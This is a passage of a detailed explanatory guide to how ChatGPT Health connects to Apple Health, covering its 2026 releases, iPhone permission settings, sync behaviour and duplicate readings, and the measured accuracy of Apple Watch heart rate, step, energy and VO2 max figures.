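# How ChatGPT Health uses Apple Health data

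## What ChatGPT Health and Apple Health are

ChatGPT Health is a feature of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, that lets people connect their own health data and ask questions about it. One source is Apple Health, the iPhone app that gathers steps, heart rate, sleep and other readings. OpenAI released a limited version on January 7, 2026, and on July 23 it began offering a redesigned one to adults in the United States. OpenAI calls the redesign "Health in ChatGPT", though it still uses "ChatGPT Health" in places, as did news coverage in November.

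### Apple Health

Apple has included the Health app on iPhones since 2014. The app mainly stores readings from devices and other apps. It sorts them by type and displays them as daily totals and longer trends.

An iPhone's motion sensors count steps and estimate how far a person walks while carrying it. Because an Apple Watch sits on the wrist, it can also measure heart rate, record workouts and track sleep. Other companies' products can add data to Apple Health too. *Health in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for the feature, lists among its examples the wearables WHOOP, Oura and Garmin, the exercise app Strava and the nutrition app MyFitnessPal. Users can also type in readings, such as a weight from the bathroom scales.

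Apple Health stores each type of reading as a separate category, so a user can share steps with another app and withhold heart rate. Apps ask for access through HealthKit, Apple's software interface for reading and writing this data. ChatGPT can only read the data, so a wrong answer in a chat does not change the stored readings.

ChatGPT's only information about a person's day is the readings that their devices and apps have passed on to Apple Health, so the connection's usefulness depends on what data is already there. Someone who leaves their phone on a desk for half the day has an incomplete step count, and someone with no wearable may have little or no heart-rate data.

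### What ChatGPT Health adds to ordinary ChatGPT

Many people asked ChatGPT about their health before the feature existed, and they can still do so without connecting anything. In an ordinary chat, though, ChatGPT has only its general knowledge and whatever the person types, uploads or has mentioned before. Someone who wonders whether evening runs are spoiling their sleep has to find the figures and copy them in. If they connect Apple Health, ChatGPT can consult the synced data, which is the copy of their readings that OpenAI holds. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the July announcement, includes an example in which ChatGPT recommends a 25-minute brisk walk after dinner based on the user's recent activity and a missed workout.

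Besides Apple Health, users can connect medical records from supported US hospital systems, as well as accounts with One Medical, a primary-care provider, and Function Health, a lab-testing company. Each source may contain information the others lack. For example, ChatGPT can consider a prescription and a cholesterol result from a hospital record alongside last month's sleep data from Apple Health. OpenAI intends the connection for the user's own records and advises anyone looking into a relative's health to use a separate account or a separate project, which is a folder of chats and files within ChatGPT.

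The feature also has its own page, the Health tab, which users open from ChatGPT's sidebar. There they can connect and remove sources, view charts of recent data, browse medical records and return to past health conversations. They can also keep a short profile of current conditions, medications and family history, and correct it when a record is out of date, for example when a hospital still lists a medication they no longer take. Since September 28, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, users have been able to select a chart, metric or record in the tab and get a personalized explanation without typing a question. ChatGPT can also provide information without being asked, for instance when new medical records arrive or when it detects a new trend in Apple Health data.

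Since January, OpenAI has said in nearly the same words that ChatGPT Health should support medical care, not replace it, and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. It tells users with urgent symptoms to seek professional help immediately. OpenAI has separate products for hospitals and doctors, ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians.

Some of the uses that OpenAI promotes are close to that boundary, such as comparing a new lab result with earlier ones, preparing questions for an appointment and choosing gentler weekend activities after an injury. A doctor may still make the medical decisions in all of these cases. The disclaimer describes what OpenAI intends the feature to do, but a person who has just read an explanation of an abnormal result could easily act on it before seeing a doctor.

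ChatGPT Health has a large potential audience. OpenAI said in July that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. Its January figure was more than 230 million worldwide, based on an analysis of conversations with identifying details removed. If OpenAI counted the same way both times, the number rose roughly 30 percent in about six months. Both figures include everyone who asks ChatGPT about health, not just ChatGPT Health users, and most of those people have probably never connected any data.

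### The January release: a separate space

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 7, 2026) presented the feature as a dedicated area inside ChatGPT. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) described it as part of a pattern in which OpenAI builds products for particular fields on top of its general models, as it had done for education with Study Mode.

ChatGPT Health first opened to a small group from a waitlist. People on ChatGPT's free plan or its paid Go, Plus and Pro plans could apply if they lived outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Users could connect medical records only in the United States, and they needed an iPhone to connect Apple Health.

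OpenAI stored health chats, files and connected apps in a space separate from the rest of the account. This space had its own memory, the details that ChatGPT keeps from conversations to personalize later ones. ChatGPT could use information from ordinary chats, such as a recent house move, to make a health conversation more relevant, but nothing from the health space could reach ordinary chats. Users could connect Apple Health and medical records only in the health space. When someone raised a health question elsewhere, ChatGPT suggested continuing in the health space, and OpenAI gave the extra privacy protections as the reason.

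The January version also connected directly to consumer apps, including Function, MyFitnessPal, Weight Watchers, the exercise company Peloton, the hiking guide AllTrails and the grocery service Instacart. Users can no longer connect most of these through ChatGPT Health. A MyFitnessPal user, for example, now shares data with Apple Health, and ChatGPT reads it from there. For iPhone owners, the redesign therefore made Apple Health the main route for fitness and nutrition data from other companies.

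OpenAI said in January that it planned to open the feature to all users on the web and on iOS, the iPhone's operating system, "in the coming weeks", but this took more than six months. In early June, OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, the help page for the first version, still directed people to the waitlist and said Android was "coming soon".

### Why OpenAI changed the design in July

The wider release began on July 23, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. It was available to logged-in users aged 18 or over in the United States, on the web and iOS, across the same four plans. The January test was open to more countries. Canadians, for example, could join its waitlist but could not get the July version. OpenAI gave no reason for the restriction in its announcement.

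The largest change was that ChatGPT can now use connected data in any conversation, with the user's permission, instead of only in the dedicated health space. OpenAI attributed the decision to its test, in which more than 70 percent of health-related conversations among people with access took place outside that space. Health questions tended to come up during other tasks. Someone planning a week of meals, for example, might want ChatGPT to allow for a food allergy, but would have had to start a new chat in the health space to get an answer that took their medical record into account. OpenAI concluded that moving to a separate space "added an unnecessary step".

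The figure is fairly strong evidence that the separation did not suit people's habits, particularly as ChatGPT was already suggesting the health space to anyone who asked a health question elsewhere. It also means that ChatGPT could not consult the testers' connected data in most of their health conversations, which removed much of the benefit of connecting it. But OpenAI did not say how many testers or conversations the percentage was based on, and the testers had signed up for early access. The figure also does not establish what they wanted. Some may have stayed in an ordinary chat out of habit, or because the question was too minor to need their records, without wanting their medical history to be available in every chat.

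The change also removed the separation that OpenAI had presented as a safeguard in January, when users could be sure that a chat about restaurants would never use their lab results. From July, that assurance depended on permissions instead. ChatGPT at first asked before using connected data, but OpenAI loosened that default in September. Memory is no longer separate either, so details from a health conversation can shape later chats on other subjects. People who prefer the old arrangement can approximate it by creating a project for their health conversations and limiting its memory to that project.

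For early testers, ChatGPT keeps the old conversations and uploads in a project called "Health Project", which they can open from the sidebar. Nothing moves from there into the Health tab automatically. The project still follows the January rules, so ChatGPT cannot use memories formed there to personalize other chats. An early tester may therefore have two places in the sidebar with "Health" in their names, one with the old conversations and the other with the new connections and charts.

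### Who can use it in December 2026

The feature remains limited to the United States and to the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which leaves out the accounts that OpenAI sells to businesses and schools. It has expanded to more devices since early November, when OpenAI's help page listed only the web and iOS. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) reported on November 17 that OpenAI had announced an expansion at the start of the month but had not set a release date. According to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*, OpenAI's release notes of November 19 announced the launch on Android, on the desktop and in dots. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*, reported the Android launch for TechRadar on November 24. At the beginning of December OpenAI described all three as still rolling out, so some eligible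 users may not have them yet.

Dots are OpenAI's personal agents, programs that keep working towards a user's goals between conversations and can act through connected apps. OpenAI introduced them on September 29 for eligible adults on its Pro and Business Premium plans, and access still depends on the subscription. Using dots with ChatGPT Health requires access to both. According to Faisal, a dot with access to health data can offer reminders and suggestions without being asked.

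Android phones use Google's Health Connect instead of Apple Health. It collects readings from Android apps and wearables in a similar way. Connecting Apple Health requires an iPhone, where the user chooses which data categories to share and waits for them to sync. The user can then ask ChatGPT about the data on another device, such as in a laptop's browser.

ChatGPT Health was for adults only at its July release, but by early November OpenAI's help page also covered teenagers whose ChatGPT accounts are linked to a parent's. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes a Health setting, on by default where the feature is available, that lets the teenager use ChatGPT Health and connect data sources. A parent can turn the setting off, which removes ChatGPT Health from the teenager's account, disconnects the sources and deletes the synced data, but leaves existing chats in place.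 If the parent later turns it back on, the teenager has to reconnect the sources. Faisal still gave 18 as the minimum age in late November, which matches the July terms but not OpenAI's current help page.

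## How Apple Health data reaches ChatGPT

The ChatGPT iPhone app reads the data categories the user has chosen and sends a copy of the data to OpenAI. Apple sets most of the rules on what the app can read, how far back it can go and when it can fetch new readings. These rules explain many of the cases in which ChatGPT finds less data than the user expected.

### Setting up the connection

Setup begins in the Health tab, which in some versions of ChatGPT is under an Explore menu or a three-dot button. The user selects "Connect Health" or "Get started" and picks Apple Health. The iPhone then displays Apple's permission screen, where the user chooses which data categories to share. The first sync then starts, and the user can connect other accounts while it runs. ChatGPT also guides them through a review of their conditions, medications and family history.

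Users who skip Apple Health at this stage can add it later under Accounts in the Health tab. In early November this option was still in the three-dot menu, so older instructions may not match the app. ChatGPT may also suggest the connection during a conversation, but the user has to complete it in the phone app. Once the sync finishes, the charts and data are also available on the web.

An app on the phone has to read the data because Apple keeps it there. According to Apple's developer guide *Protecting user privacy*, the user's device stores all HealthKit data locally and encrypts it when the user locks the device. Many people also keep a copy in iCloud, Apple's online storage. With two-factor authentication turned on, that copy is end-to-end encrypted and Apple cannot read it, so OpenAI cannot collect the readings from Apple's servers. Terra, a company that supplies connections to Apple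 Health, warns developers on its support page *Apple Health background delivery not configured* that web apps cannot connect to Apple Health at all.

That does not fully explain why OpenAI requires an iPhone. Apple extended HealthKit to the iPad in June 2023, and according to its *HealthKit updates*, health data sync automatically between a person's iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch. OpenAI gives no reason for the requirement.

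### What the permission screen controls

OpenAI and Apple have a partnership that lets Siri pass questions to ChatGPT, but it doesn't give OpenAI special access to health data. iDrop News' *OpenAI Beats Apple to the Punch with 'ChatGPT Health'* pointed out in January 2026 that the ChatGPT app has to ask for permission like any other company's app.

HealthKit has separate permissions for reading and writing each category of data. The permission screen lists every category the app has requested. Once the user has responded to all of them, Apple does not show the screen again unless the app requests something new. To change their choices later, the user has to go to the iPhone's settings. OpenAI gives the path as Settings > Apps > Health > Data Access & Devices > ChatGPT.

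Since iOS 27, the 2026 version of the iPhone's software, the screen has had a second stage where the user chooses how far back an app can read. *iOS 27 Health permissions*, a post on Apple's developer forum, lists the two choices as "Past 30 Days and Future Data" and "All Recorded Data and Future Data". The user must pick one before tapping Allow. ChatGPT's July release came before iOS 27, so people who connected at the start were not given this choice.

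The decision matters for ChatGPT because many of the questions OpenAI suggests are about change over time. Someone who picks 30 days in December cannot find out whether their resting heart rate is lower than last winter. The developer who wrote the post expected many people to pick the shorter period without realizing what they would lose, and then to blame the app for its empty charts. The limit also protects privacy less over time, because it only fixes a starting date and the app can still read everything recorded after it. After a year of use, the app would have about 13 months of data.

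Some iPhone owners also see later prompts to review an app's access. One developer on Apple's *Health & Fitness* forum described a prompt reporting 177 accesses in 24 hours, but did not know what iOS counted as one access. A high count for ChatGPT would not necessarily mean that the app had sent data to OpenAI that many times.

ChatGPT can only read Apple Health data, so it cannot log a weight there or delete a workout that the watch recorded by mistake. Users can ask it during a conversation to update their ChatGPT profile, but this does not change Apple Health or the hospital's records. A person who also keeps a medication list in Apple Health has to correct that list separately.

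### When ChatGPT finds no data

Through HealthKit, an app can check whether it has permission to write to a category of data, but not whether it has permission to read it. If the user has refused read access, every request for that category comes back empty, just as it would if the user had never recorded anything, according to Apple's *Protecting access to user's health data*, part of the company's security documentation. Apple hides refusals because they can reveal health information. If an app could detect that someone had blood glucose readings but would not share them, its developer could guess that the person had diabetes.

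A category of data can be empty for several reasons. If ChatGPT finds no sleep data, the user may have refused access or withdrawn it later, may own no device that tracks sleep, or may take their watch off at night. A sleep app may not have passed its readings to Apple Health, or the first sync may not have finished. The only statement that is true in all of these cases is that ChatGPT has no sleep data available. "You haven't been tracking your sleep" would be a guess, and advice that treated missing workouts as a month without exercise could be badly wrong.

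Apple's *HKHealthStore*, a reference page for developers, describes a function that returns the earliest date from which an app may read a category of data. An app can use it to detect the 30-day limit and tell the user why older data are missing. OpenAI has not said whether ChatGPT does this.

Only the user can check the rest. OpenAI recommends checking the categories in the iPhone's settings first, then the sync status in ChatGPT. The user can also open the category in Apple Health to see whether there is any data to share. If the readings are there and the permission is on, the problem lies between the phone and OpenAI.

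A category also appears empty to ChatGPT after a user withdraws permission to read it, because iOS blocks access without notifying the app. OpenAI promises to delete synced data when a user disconnects Apple Health entirely, but its help page does not cover data already copied from a single category that the user later withdraws. OpenAI may therefore still have old heart rate readings after a user switches off that category.

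### Data from other wearables and apps

Readings from a WHOOP band or an Oura ring pass through the maker's app to Apple Health, where ChatGPT can read them. The user has to allow the maker's app to write to Apple Health, which is easy to overlook, and allow ChatGPT to read from it.

The setting is under App Settings > Integrations in the WHOOP app, Settings > Data Sharing in the Oura app, and Settings > Connected Apps in the Garmin Connect app. For other apps, including Strava and MyFitnessPal, OpenAI directs users to the Data Access & Devices list in the iPhone's settings, where they can select what each app shares.

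Users give ChatGPT access to Apple Health by data category, not by device. If it has access to heart rate, it can read heart rate data from an Apple Watch, a WHOOP band and a Garmin watch. A user who wants to keep only the WHOOP readings from ChatGPT has to stop WHOOP from writing them to Apple Health. Wearable companies cannot see which other apps have access, so WHOOP does not learn through HealthKit that ChatGPT is reading its data.

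The direct connections in the January version let Peloton recommend classes in a health chat and Instacart turn a meal plan into a grocery order. To do this, an app might receive relevant parts of the conversation and details such as the user's IP address and approximate location. OpenAI kept these apps off until the user enabled them. The Apple Health route has none of these functions, but it also sends nothing back to the fitness company.

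Articles that list Peloton, AllTrails, Instacart or Weight Watchers as connections, such as iDrop News's from January, have been out of date since July. *ChatGPT's Apple Health Integration Now Rolling Out to U.S. Users*, MacRumors' article on the July release, mentions only medical records and Apple Health.

The indirect route has its own gaps. Each company decides which data its app writes to Apple Health, and it may leave out older readings, leaderboard positions, and proprietary scores such as sleep ratings. In *Garmin Connect only synced most recent 30 day data to Apple Health*, a forum thread from 2022, a new iPhone owner reported that Garmin had transferred only the previous month of data, and another user replied that this was normal. Garmin may have changed this since. Where such a limit exists, choosing "All Recorded Data" for ChatGPT won't retrieve the earlier readings, because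 they never reached Apple Health.

Cost can also be an obstacle. MacRumors reported in October 2026 that Withings, which makes smart scales, requires a subscription for automatic syncing to Apple Health if the customer opens an account on or after October 13. The subscription costs $99.50 a year in the United States. New customers who don't subscribe can still enter their weight in Apple Health by hand.

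### The first sync and later updates

In June, OpenAI told testers that the first sync could take anywhere from minutes to hours. In its July announcement, it said only "a few minutes", and it now adds on its help page that large histories may take longer. This suggests that ChatGPT copies more than the last few weeks of data when it has permission, but OpenAI has not published how much history ChatGPT copies.

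Several years of Apple Watch data can add up to a very large history. One developer on the *Health & Fitness* forum used to copy 90 days of data for each new user, which was enough to establish trends. Under iOS 27, the only options were 30 days or everything, and a full copy was still running after more than an hour and had already filled hundreds of thousands of database rows. ChatGPT may copy the data more efficiently, but it has to handle a similar volume. OpenAI advised testers whose sync appeared stuck to keep the app open and online, and to turn the permissions off and on again.

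To receive new readings after that, an app can register with HealthKit for updates to a category, and iOS then starts the app in the background when something changes. The app can ask to start after every change, or at most once an hour, a day or a week, according to Apple's *HKUpdateFrequency*. Apple also limits how often some categories trigger updates. In another forum thread, *Clarification on HealthKit Observer Delivery Frequency and BGTaskScheduler Behavior*, an Apple engineer confirmed that step counts trigger an update at most once an hour, even if the app has asked for immediate ones.

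According to Apple's *Executing observer queries*, the update signals only that something has changed, and the app must then request the data. That request may fail if the phone is locked, because apps lose access to health data ten minutes after it locks and regain access when the owner next unlocks it. Background updates can also stop altogether. Validic, another company that connects health apps, says in *Apple Health Behavior* that syncing through its software stops when the user swipes the app away or restarts the phone, and resumes only when they reopen the app.

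In a November 7 test that illustrates the delay, the developer of a calorie-tracking app added 40 kilocalories to Apple Health by hand shortly after 7:03 a.m. The phone's log showed that iOS had scheduled the app's next background update for 8:03. The new reading did not arrive when the developer unlocked the phone at 7:05, but it arrived immediately when the developer opened the app at 7:08. This was a single test of an app other than ChatGPT, and the developer was asking Apple whether the behavior was normal.

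OpenAI has not published how often ChatGPT syncs Apple Health data, or whether it uses background updates. ChatGPT can notify users of new trends in this data, so some syncing probably happens without a request from the user. There may be a "Sync now" button for medical providers, but OpenAI describes only a status display for Apple Health, so it is sensible to open ChatGPT on the iPhone and check that status before asking about the current day. Someone who asks from a laptop about last night's sleep while their iPhone is still locked may get an answer that doesn't include that night.

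### Individual readings, daily totals and duplicates

HealthKit stores each reading as a "sample", such as one heart-rate measurement or the steps from a short stretch of walking. An app can request the samples or have HealthKit calculate statistics from them, such as daily totals. OpenAI has not said which ChatGPT receives. The charts in the Health tab do not show which, since a program can draw a daily chart from either.

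According to *Five-Second Heart Rate*, a developer's blog post about the Apple Watch Series 12, earlier watches took a background reading at most once every five minutes while the wearer was still. The new model measures every five seconds, which would produce 17,280 readings a day if it saved them all to Apple Health. The post doesn't make clear whether it does. A daily average takes up far less space, but ChatGPT could not use it to tell someone how their heart rate had changed during a stressful meeting.

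Samples can also duplicate each other. When a person walks with a phone in their pocket and a watch on their wrist, both devices count the same steps, and Apple Health keeps both sets. To avoid counting the steps twice, it ranks the sources and uses the higher-ranked one in the daily total wherever two counts overlap. By default, readings the user typed in rank first, then those from the iPhone and Apple Watch, then those from other apps and devices. The user can change the order for each category.

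HealthKit can also merge sources this way for other apps, according to Apple's *HealthKit* overview. An app that requests daily step statistics gets the merged figure, but one that collects the individual samples has to handle the overlap itself. If it added them all up, a walk of 3,000 steps could be counted as 6,000. Each sample includes an identifier for the app that stored it, which can be used to separate the sources. Workouts can overlap too, because Strava and an Apple Watch may each save a record of the same bike ride.

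Several developers have found that statistics queries on iOS 27 sometimes return no daily totals for days that have samples. In *Intermittent missing historical step counts from HKStatisticsCollectionQuery on iOS 27 beta*, a company described a customer whose app could retrieve only two days of steps on August 16. The app treated the earlier days as zero, although Apple Health displayed the correct counts. The same request had worked on August 14 and worked again on August 18. Reports of similar gaps continued after the beta, and one developer found that shifting the date range slightly could restore the missing totals.

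None of these reports is about ChatGPT, and OpenAI has not described the design that would determine whether it has either problem. A user can check for both by comparing ChatGPT's step count for one day with the total in Apple Health. A count close to double that total suggests that ChatGPT has added together the steps from two devices, and a count of zero on a day with plenty of steps suggests that the data did not come through.

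## Which activity and fitness metrics it reads, and how accurate they are

ChatGPT can read workouts, sleep, heart rate and several kinds of activity data from Apple Health, but OpenAI's announcement, help page and privacy notice do not list every metric it can read. An Apple Watch's heart rate readings are usually within a few beats per minute of the true rate, but its calorie figures are off by more than a quarter on average. Errors in these readings can carry over into ChatGPT's answers.

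### Evidence for what ChatGPT reads

OpenAI named sleep, activity and workouts in its July announcement. The November 19, 2026 version of OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* adds vital signs such as heart rate, but the notice covers hospital records as well as Apple Health, so these could come from either. The help page for the January version of ChatGPT Health mentioned movement, sleep and activity patterns "and other wellness signals", which could cover almost anything in Apple Health.

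"Activity" could mean steps alone, or also calories, stairs and time spent standing. A screenshot on OpenAI's help page shows a chart of cycling distance beside an explanation of the person's recent activity. ChatGPT can therefore read at least one kind of distance, but the screenshot doesn't show whether it also reads swimming distance.

The best outside evidence is a Washington Post columnist's account of using the January version, *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The columnist describes sharing 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, and ChatGPT's answers also drew on resting heart rate, heart rate variability, VO2 max and sleep. The column mentions weight and blood pressure too, but the columnist had connected medical records by then, so those could have come from a doctor's office. The column does not describe the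 iPhone's permission screen. OpenAI has since redesigned the feature, so the current list of metrics could be different.

MacRumors' *Apple Health Integration Seemingly Coming to ChatGPT* (2025) described an image hidden in the app's code that suggested ChatGPT would read activity, sleep, diet, breathing and hearing data. This was a month before the first release, so it is only weak evidence of what ChatGPT reads now.

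HealthKit offers far more metrics than any of these sources mention. For example, *Targeted Real-Time Assessment of Chronic Pain (TRAC-Pain) in Youth*, a medical study protocol, includes breathing rate, standing time, sleep phases, walking speed and step length among the data researchers collect through HealthKit. ChatGPT may or may not request these, but an iPhone user can check the list of categories on the permission screen.

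The last column of this table shows how much evidence there is that ChatGPT Health reads each of ten common metrics. "Named" means OpenAI mentions the metric, "screenshot" means it appears in one of OpenAI's images, and "tester" means the columnist saw ChatGPT use it. "HealthKit only" means apps can request the metric, but neither OpenAI nor the columnist mentions it specifically.

| Metric | Definition | Unit | How the device obtains it | Evidence |
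|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Steps walked or run | Count | Measured: software detects steps in motion-sensor data | Tester |
| Distance | Ground covered on foot, by bike or in another way | Kilometers or miles | Measured by GPS outdoors; otherwise often estimated from movement | Screenshot (cycling) |
| Active energy | Energy used through movement, beyond what the body uses at rest | Kilocalories | Estimated from heart rate, motion and personal details | HealthKit only |
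| Exercise minutes | Time spent moving at least as intensely as in a brisk walk | Minutes | Estimated from motion and heart rate | HealthKit only |
| Workouts | Exercise sessions, each with a type, start and end | Sessions; duration in minutes | Recorded when the user starts a session or accepts the watch's prompt | Named |
| Heart rate | Heartbeats per minute | Beats per minute | Measured with a light sensor | Named; tester |
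| Resting heart rate | Heart rate during inactivity | Beats per minute | Estimated from heart rate readings and motion data | Tester |
| Heart rate variability | Variation in the time between heartbeats | Milliseconds | Calculated from the timing of the pulse | Tester |
| VO2 max | The most oxygen the body can use during exercise, relative to weight | Milliliters per kilogram per minute | Estimated from heart rate and speed during outdoor exercise | Tester |
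| Sleep stages | Time awake and in REM, core (lighter) and deep sleep | Minutes or hours | Estimated from wrist sensors | Sleep named; stages HealthKit only |

Many of these numbers are estimates, though Apple Health displays them the same way as direct measurements. Lepley, Davis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research* that such metrics depend on company algorithms, assumptions and the user's details as well as on sensors. For example, someone who has lost 15 kilograms without updating their weight in Apple Health may get a less accurate calorie figure even if their watch is working perfectly.

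### Heart rate

An Apple Watch measures heart rate by shining light into the skin and detecting how the reflection changes as blood pulses through the wrist. Researchers test its accuracy by comparing its readings with those from an electrocardiogram or a chest strap, both of which detect the heart's electrical signals.

The largest body of evidence is a January 2026 review by researchers at University College Dublin, which covers 82 studies, 430,052 people and 14 Apple Watch metrics. *Apple Watch Heart Rate Accuracy* (Zych, 2026), written for a company that builds health software, summarizes the findings. On average, the watch's heart rate reading was 0.27 beats per minute below the reference. This average difference, called the bias, can be close to zero even when individual readings are far too high or too low, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

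Researchers therefore also calculate limits of agreement, the range that should contain about 95 percent of the differences between the watch and the reference. For heart rate, the limits were 7.19 beats per minute below and 6.64 above. If the watch displays 70, the true rate is probably between 63 and 77. That is accurate enough to distinguish rest from exercise, but a three-beat difference between two single readings may just be measurement error.

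Choe and Kang (2025), in *Apple watch accuracy in monitoring health metrics*, reached a similar result from 56 studies. They used the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average size of the errors, each taken as a percentage of the reference value, whether it was too high or too low. For heart rate it was 4.43 percent, according to MacTech's *New study finds that the Apple Watch accurately measures some* (2025). At a true rate of 150 beats per minute, that is about seven beats.

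Heart rate is harder to measure during movement. In several studies in the Dublin review, errors were larger during running and cycling than during walking or sitting. The sensor may lose contact with the skin or pick up the rhythm of a runner's steps instead of the pulse. Darker skin can also weaken the optical signal and increase the error. Most of the review's participants were male, so the averages may apply less well to women.

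Apple tested the heart rate accuracy of its Series 12 and Ultra 4 watches against a chest strap. According to *Apple Watch 12 heart rate white paper* (2026), a review on the independent sports-technology blog the5krunner, 1,460 people enrolled and 1,254 provided usable comparisons. Apple Watch was more accurate overall than six competing devices, both during workouts and in everyday activities. The blogger praised the design but noted that Apple controlled the protocol and the analysis. Participants did each activity for only 15 to 20 minutes, and Apple excluded people with tattoos where the device sits. Apple also did not disclose how often its watch discarded uncertain readings, and the comparison would favor the watch if it discarded more than the competitors did.

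Other research supports the general finding. *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring*, which combines earlier reviews, found that Apple Watch had the most consistently high ratings for heart rate among 42 devices. *Accuracy of Apple Watch to Measure Cardiovascular Indices* (Khushhal, Mohamed and Elsayed, 2025) tested the watch on 260 heart patients, 70 of whom had an irregular rhythm, and judged its heart rate readings excellent at rest and during mild to moderate exercise.

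Even accurate readings can be too far apart to answer some questions. The Series 12 measures every five seconds during the day, but the5krunner reports that HealthKit receives a background reading only every 30 seconds. In a comment on the review, an app developer who wore an Ultra 4 overnight counted 108 readings in seven hours, or about one every four minutes. ChatGPT could easily miss a brief spike between two of those readings.

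### Steps, distance and exercise minutes

Step counts are less accurate than heart rate but good enough for most everyday questions. The average error in Choe and Kang's analysis was 8.17 percent. With an error of that size, a reading of 8,000 steps means the person took about 7,400 if the watch overcounted or 8,700 if it undercounted, and both are fairly active days.

The watch is most accurate when someone walks on flat ground at a normal speed. Zych lists pushing a stroller, using walking poles, carrying heavy loads and taking very short walks among the situations that reduce accuracy. In *Why your smartwatch may be misleading your doctor*, researchers counted older adults' steps by hand and compared the totals with those from an Apple Watch Series 8. The watch consistently undercounted steps when people walked with assistance, especially with a walker, probably because a hand gripping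 the frame barely swings. If ChatGPT told such a person to walk more, the advice might be based on a step count that was too low.

Older data can also be less accurate than newer data. *Advancement in wrist worn physical activity trackers*, a 2026 review, describes the devices' development from simple sensors that detected movement in only one direction. In studies from 2015 to 2017, step errors ranged from less than 2 percent to more than 26 percent, depending on the device and the conditions. A ten-year chart of steps in Apple Health may combine readings from several generations of trackers in a single line.

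A device that counts steps accurately can still measure distance poorly. In one test in the same review, a Fitbit One miscounted steps by less than 1.3 percent but was less accurate on distance. Without GPS, a device has to estimate distance from movement, but stride length changes with speed and terrain.

Exercise minutes have a different weakness, because each minute either counts or does not. Someone whose usual walk is right at the threshold for "brisk" could get 30 minutes of credit one day and 10 the next for almost the same effort. Zych gives no error figure for exercise minutes, so they are safer to treat as a rough record of harder activity.

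### Energy, and what 500 kilocalories could mean

Energy use had the largest and least consistent errors in the Dublin review. To measure it accurately, researchers have a person breathe through a mask and calculate it from the oxygen they take in and the carbon dioxide they breathe out. A watch estimates it from heart rate, motion and details such as age and weight. An error in any of these affects the result, and two people of the same weight can use different amounts of energy on the same run.

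Choe and Kang's average error for energy was 27.96 percent. Suppose ChatGPT reads a workout of 500 kilocalories from Apple Health. The percentage is relative to the true value, so the calculation has to work backwards from the reading:

- If the watch is 27.96 percent too high, the true value is 500 ÷ 1.2796, or about 391 kilocalories.
- If it is 27.96 percent too low, the true value is 500 ÷ 0.7204, or about 694 kilocalories.

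Some readings will fall outside the range of 391 to 694, because 27.96 percent is an average error. If the errors followed a normal distribution centered on zero, about four readings in ten would fall outside it. The percentage is also only a rough guide to the active energy figure, because it comes from studies of energy expenditure in general, while Apple Health separates active energy from the energy the body uses at rest.

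Errors of this size matter most to people who are trying to lose weight. Someone who eats an extra 500 kilocalories after each workout but burned only 391 takes in 109 too many, which adds up to about 2,200 over 20 workouts. Zych reports that the errors had no consistent direction across studies, so the watch may overestimate for one person and underestimate for another, and subtracting a standard percentage won't correct it.

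Active energy readings are more useful for rough comparisons. If one bike ride has twice the active energy of another on the same watch, it was probably harder. ChatGPT can reasonably use that difference to suggest a rest day, but it has much less basis for setting a daily calorie target to the nearest 50.

### VO2 max

A laboratory measures a person's maximum oxygen use with a mask while they run on a treadmill until they are close to exhaustion. An Apple Watch estimates it from heart rate and speed during ordinary outdoor walks, runs and hikes, along with the person's age, sex, height and weight. Someone who can move quickly at a low heart rate usually gets a higher estimate.

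To estimate VO2 max, the watch needs fairly flat ground, good GPS and heart rate signals, and a heart rate about 30 percent above the resting level. A person who exercises only on an indoor bike may therefore have no estimate.

Lambe, Schumann and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10*, compared the watch with the treadmill test in Dublin. They recruited 40 healthy adults and analyzed 35. Four of the other five had not worn the watch or exercised enough to get an estimate within a week. The watch's average estimate was 45.26 milliliters per kilogram per minute, 6.25 below the laboratory average of 51.51. The mean absolute percentage error was 13.2 percent.

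Individual errors varied widely around the average. The differences between watch and laboratory readings averaged −6.25, with a standard deviation of 6.11, so the 95 percent limits of agreement were −18.23 to 5.73. If someone's watch displays 45, their true VO2 max could plausibly be from 39 to 63. The researchers also sorted the 35 participants into bands relative to people of their age and sex. The watch put only five in the correct band and was at least two bands off for 18.

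These participants averaged about 23 years old, and 25 of them were in roughly the top fifth for fitness. The watch underestimated this fitter group by 7.79 on average and the other ten people by only 2.41. *Assessing the Accuracy of Smartwatch-Based Estimation of Maximum Oxygen Uptake*, a study of the Series 7 with 19 participants, also reported a larger percentage error for people with excellent fitness (21.47 percent) than for those with poor fitness (10.71 percent), but the small sample makes these figures imprecise. Together, the studies suggest that the watch will read low for a very fit young runner, but they provide little evidence about an unfit 60-year-old.

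Apple's own validation found a much smaller bias, averaging 1.2 and 1.4. The independent studies used different people and watches, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap is still a good reason not to rely on Apple's figures alone.

The size of the error matters because doctors associate VO2 max with long-term health. Lambe and colleagues cite research in which each increase of 3.5 mL/kg/min was associated with an 11 percent lower risk of death. The watch's average error was almost twice that increase, so a single estimate is weak evidence for any statement about a person's life expectancy or heart health.

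Hot weather, caffeine or a heavy backpack can raise the heart rate during a walk, which may make the watch underestimate the user's fitness. ChatGPT would have no information about the backpack unless the user mentioned it.

### Heart rate variability

When a heart beats 60 times a minute, the gaps between beats average 1,000 milliseconds, but one gap might be 970 and the next 1,020. Apple Health's standard measure of heart rate variability is the standard deviation of these gaps, or roughly how far they typically are from their average.

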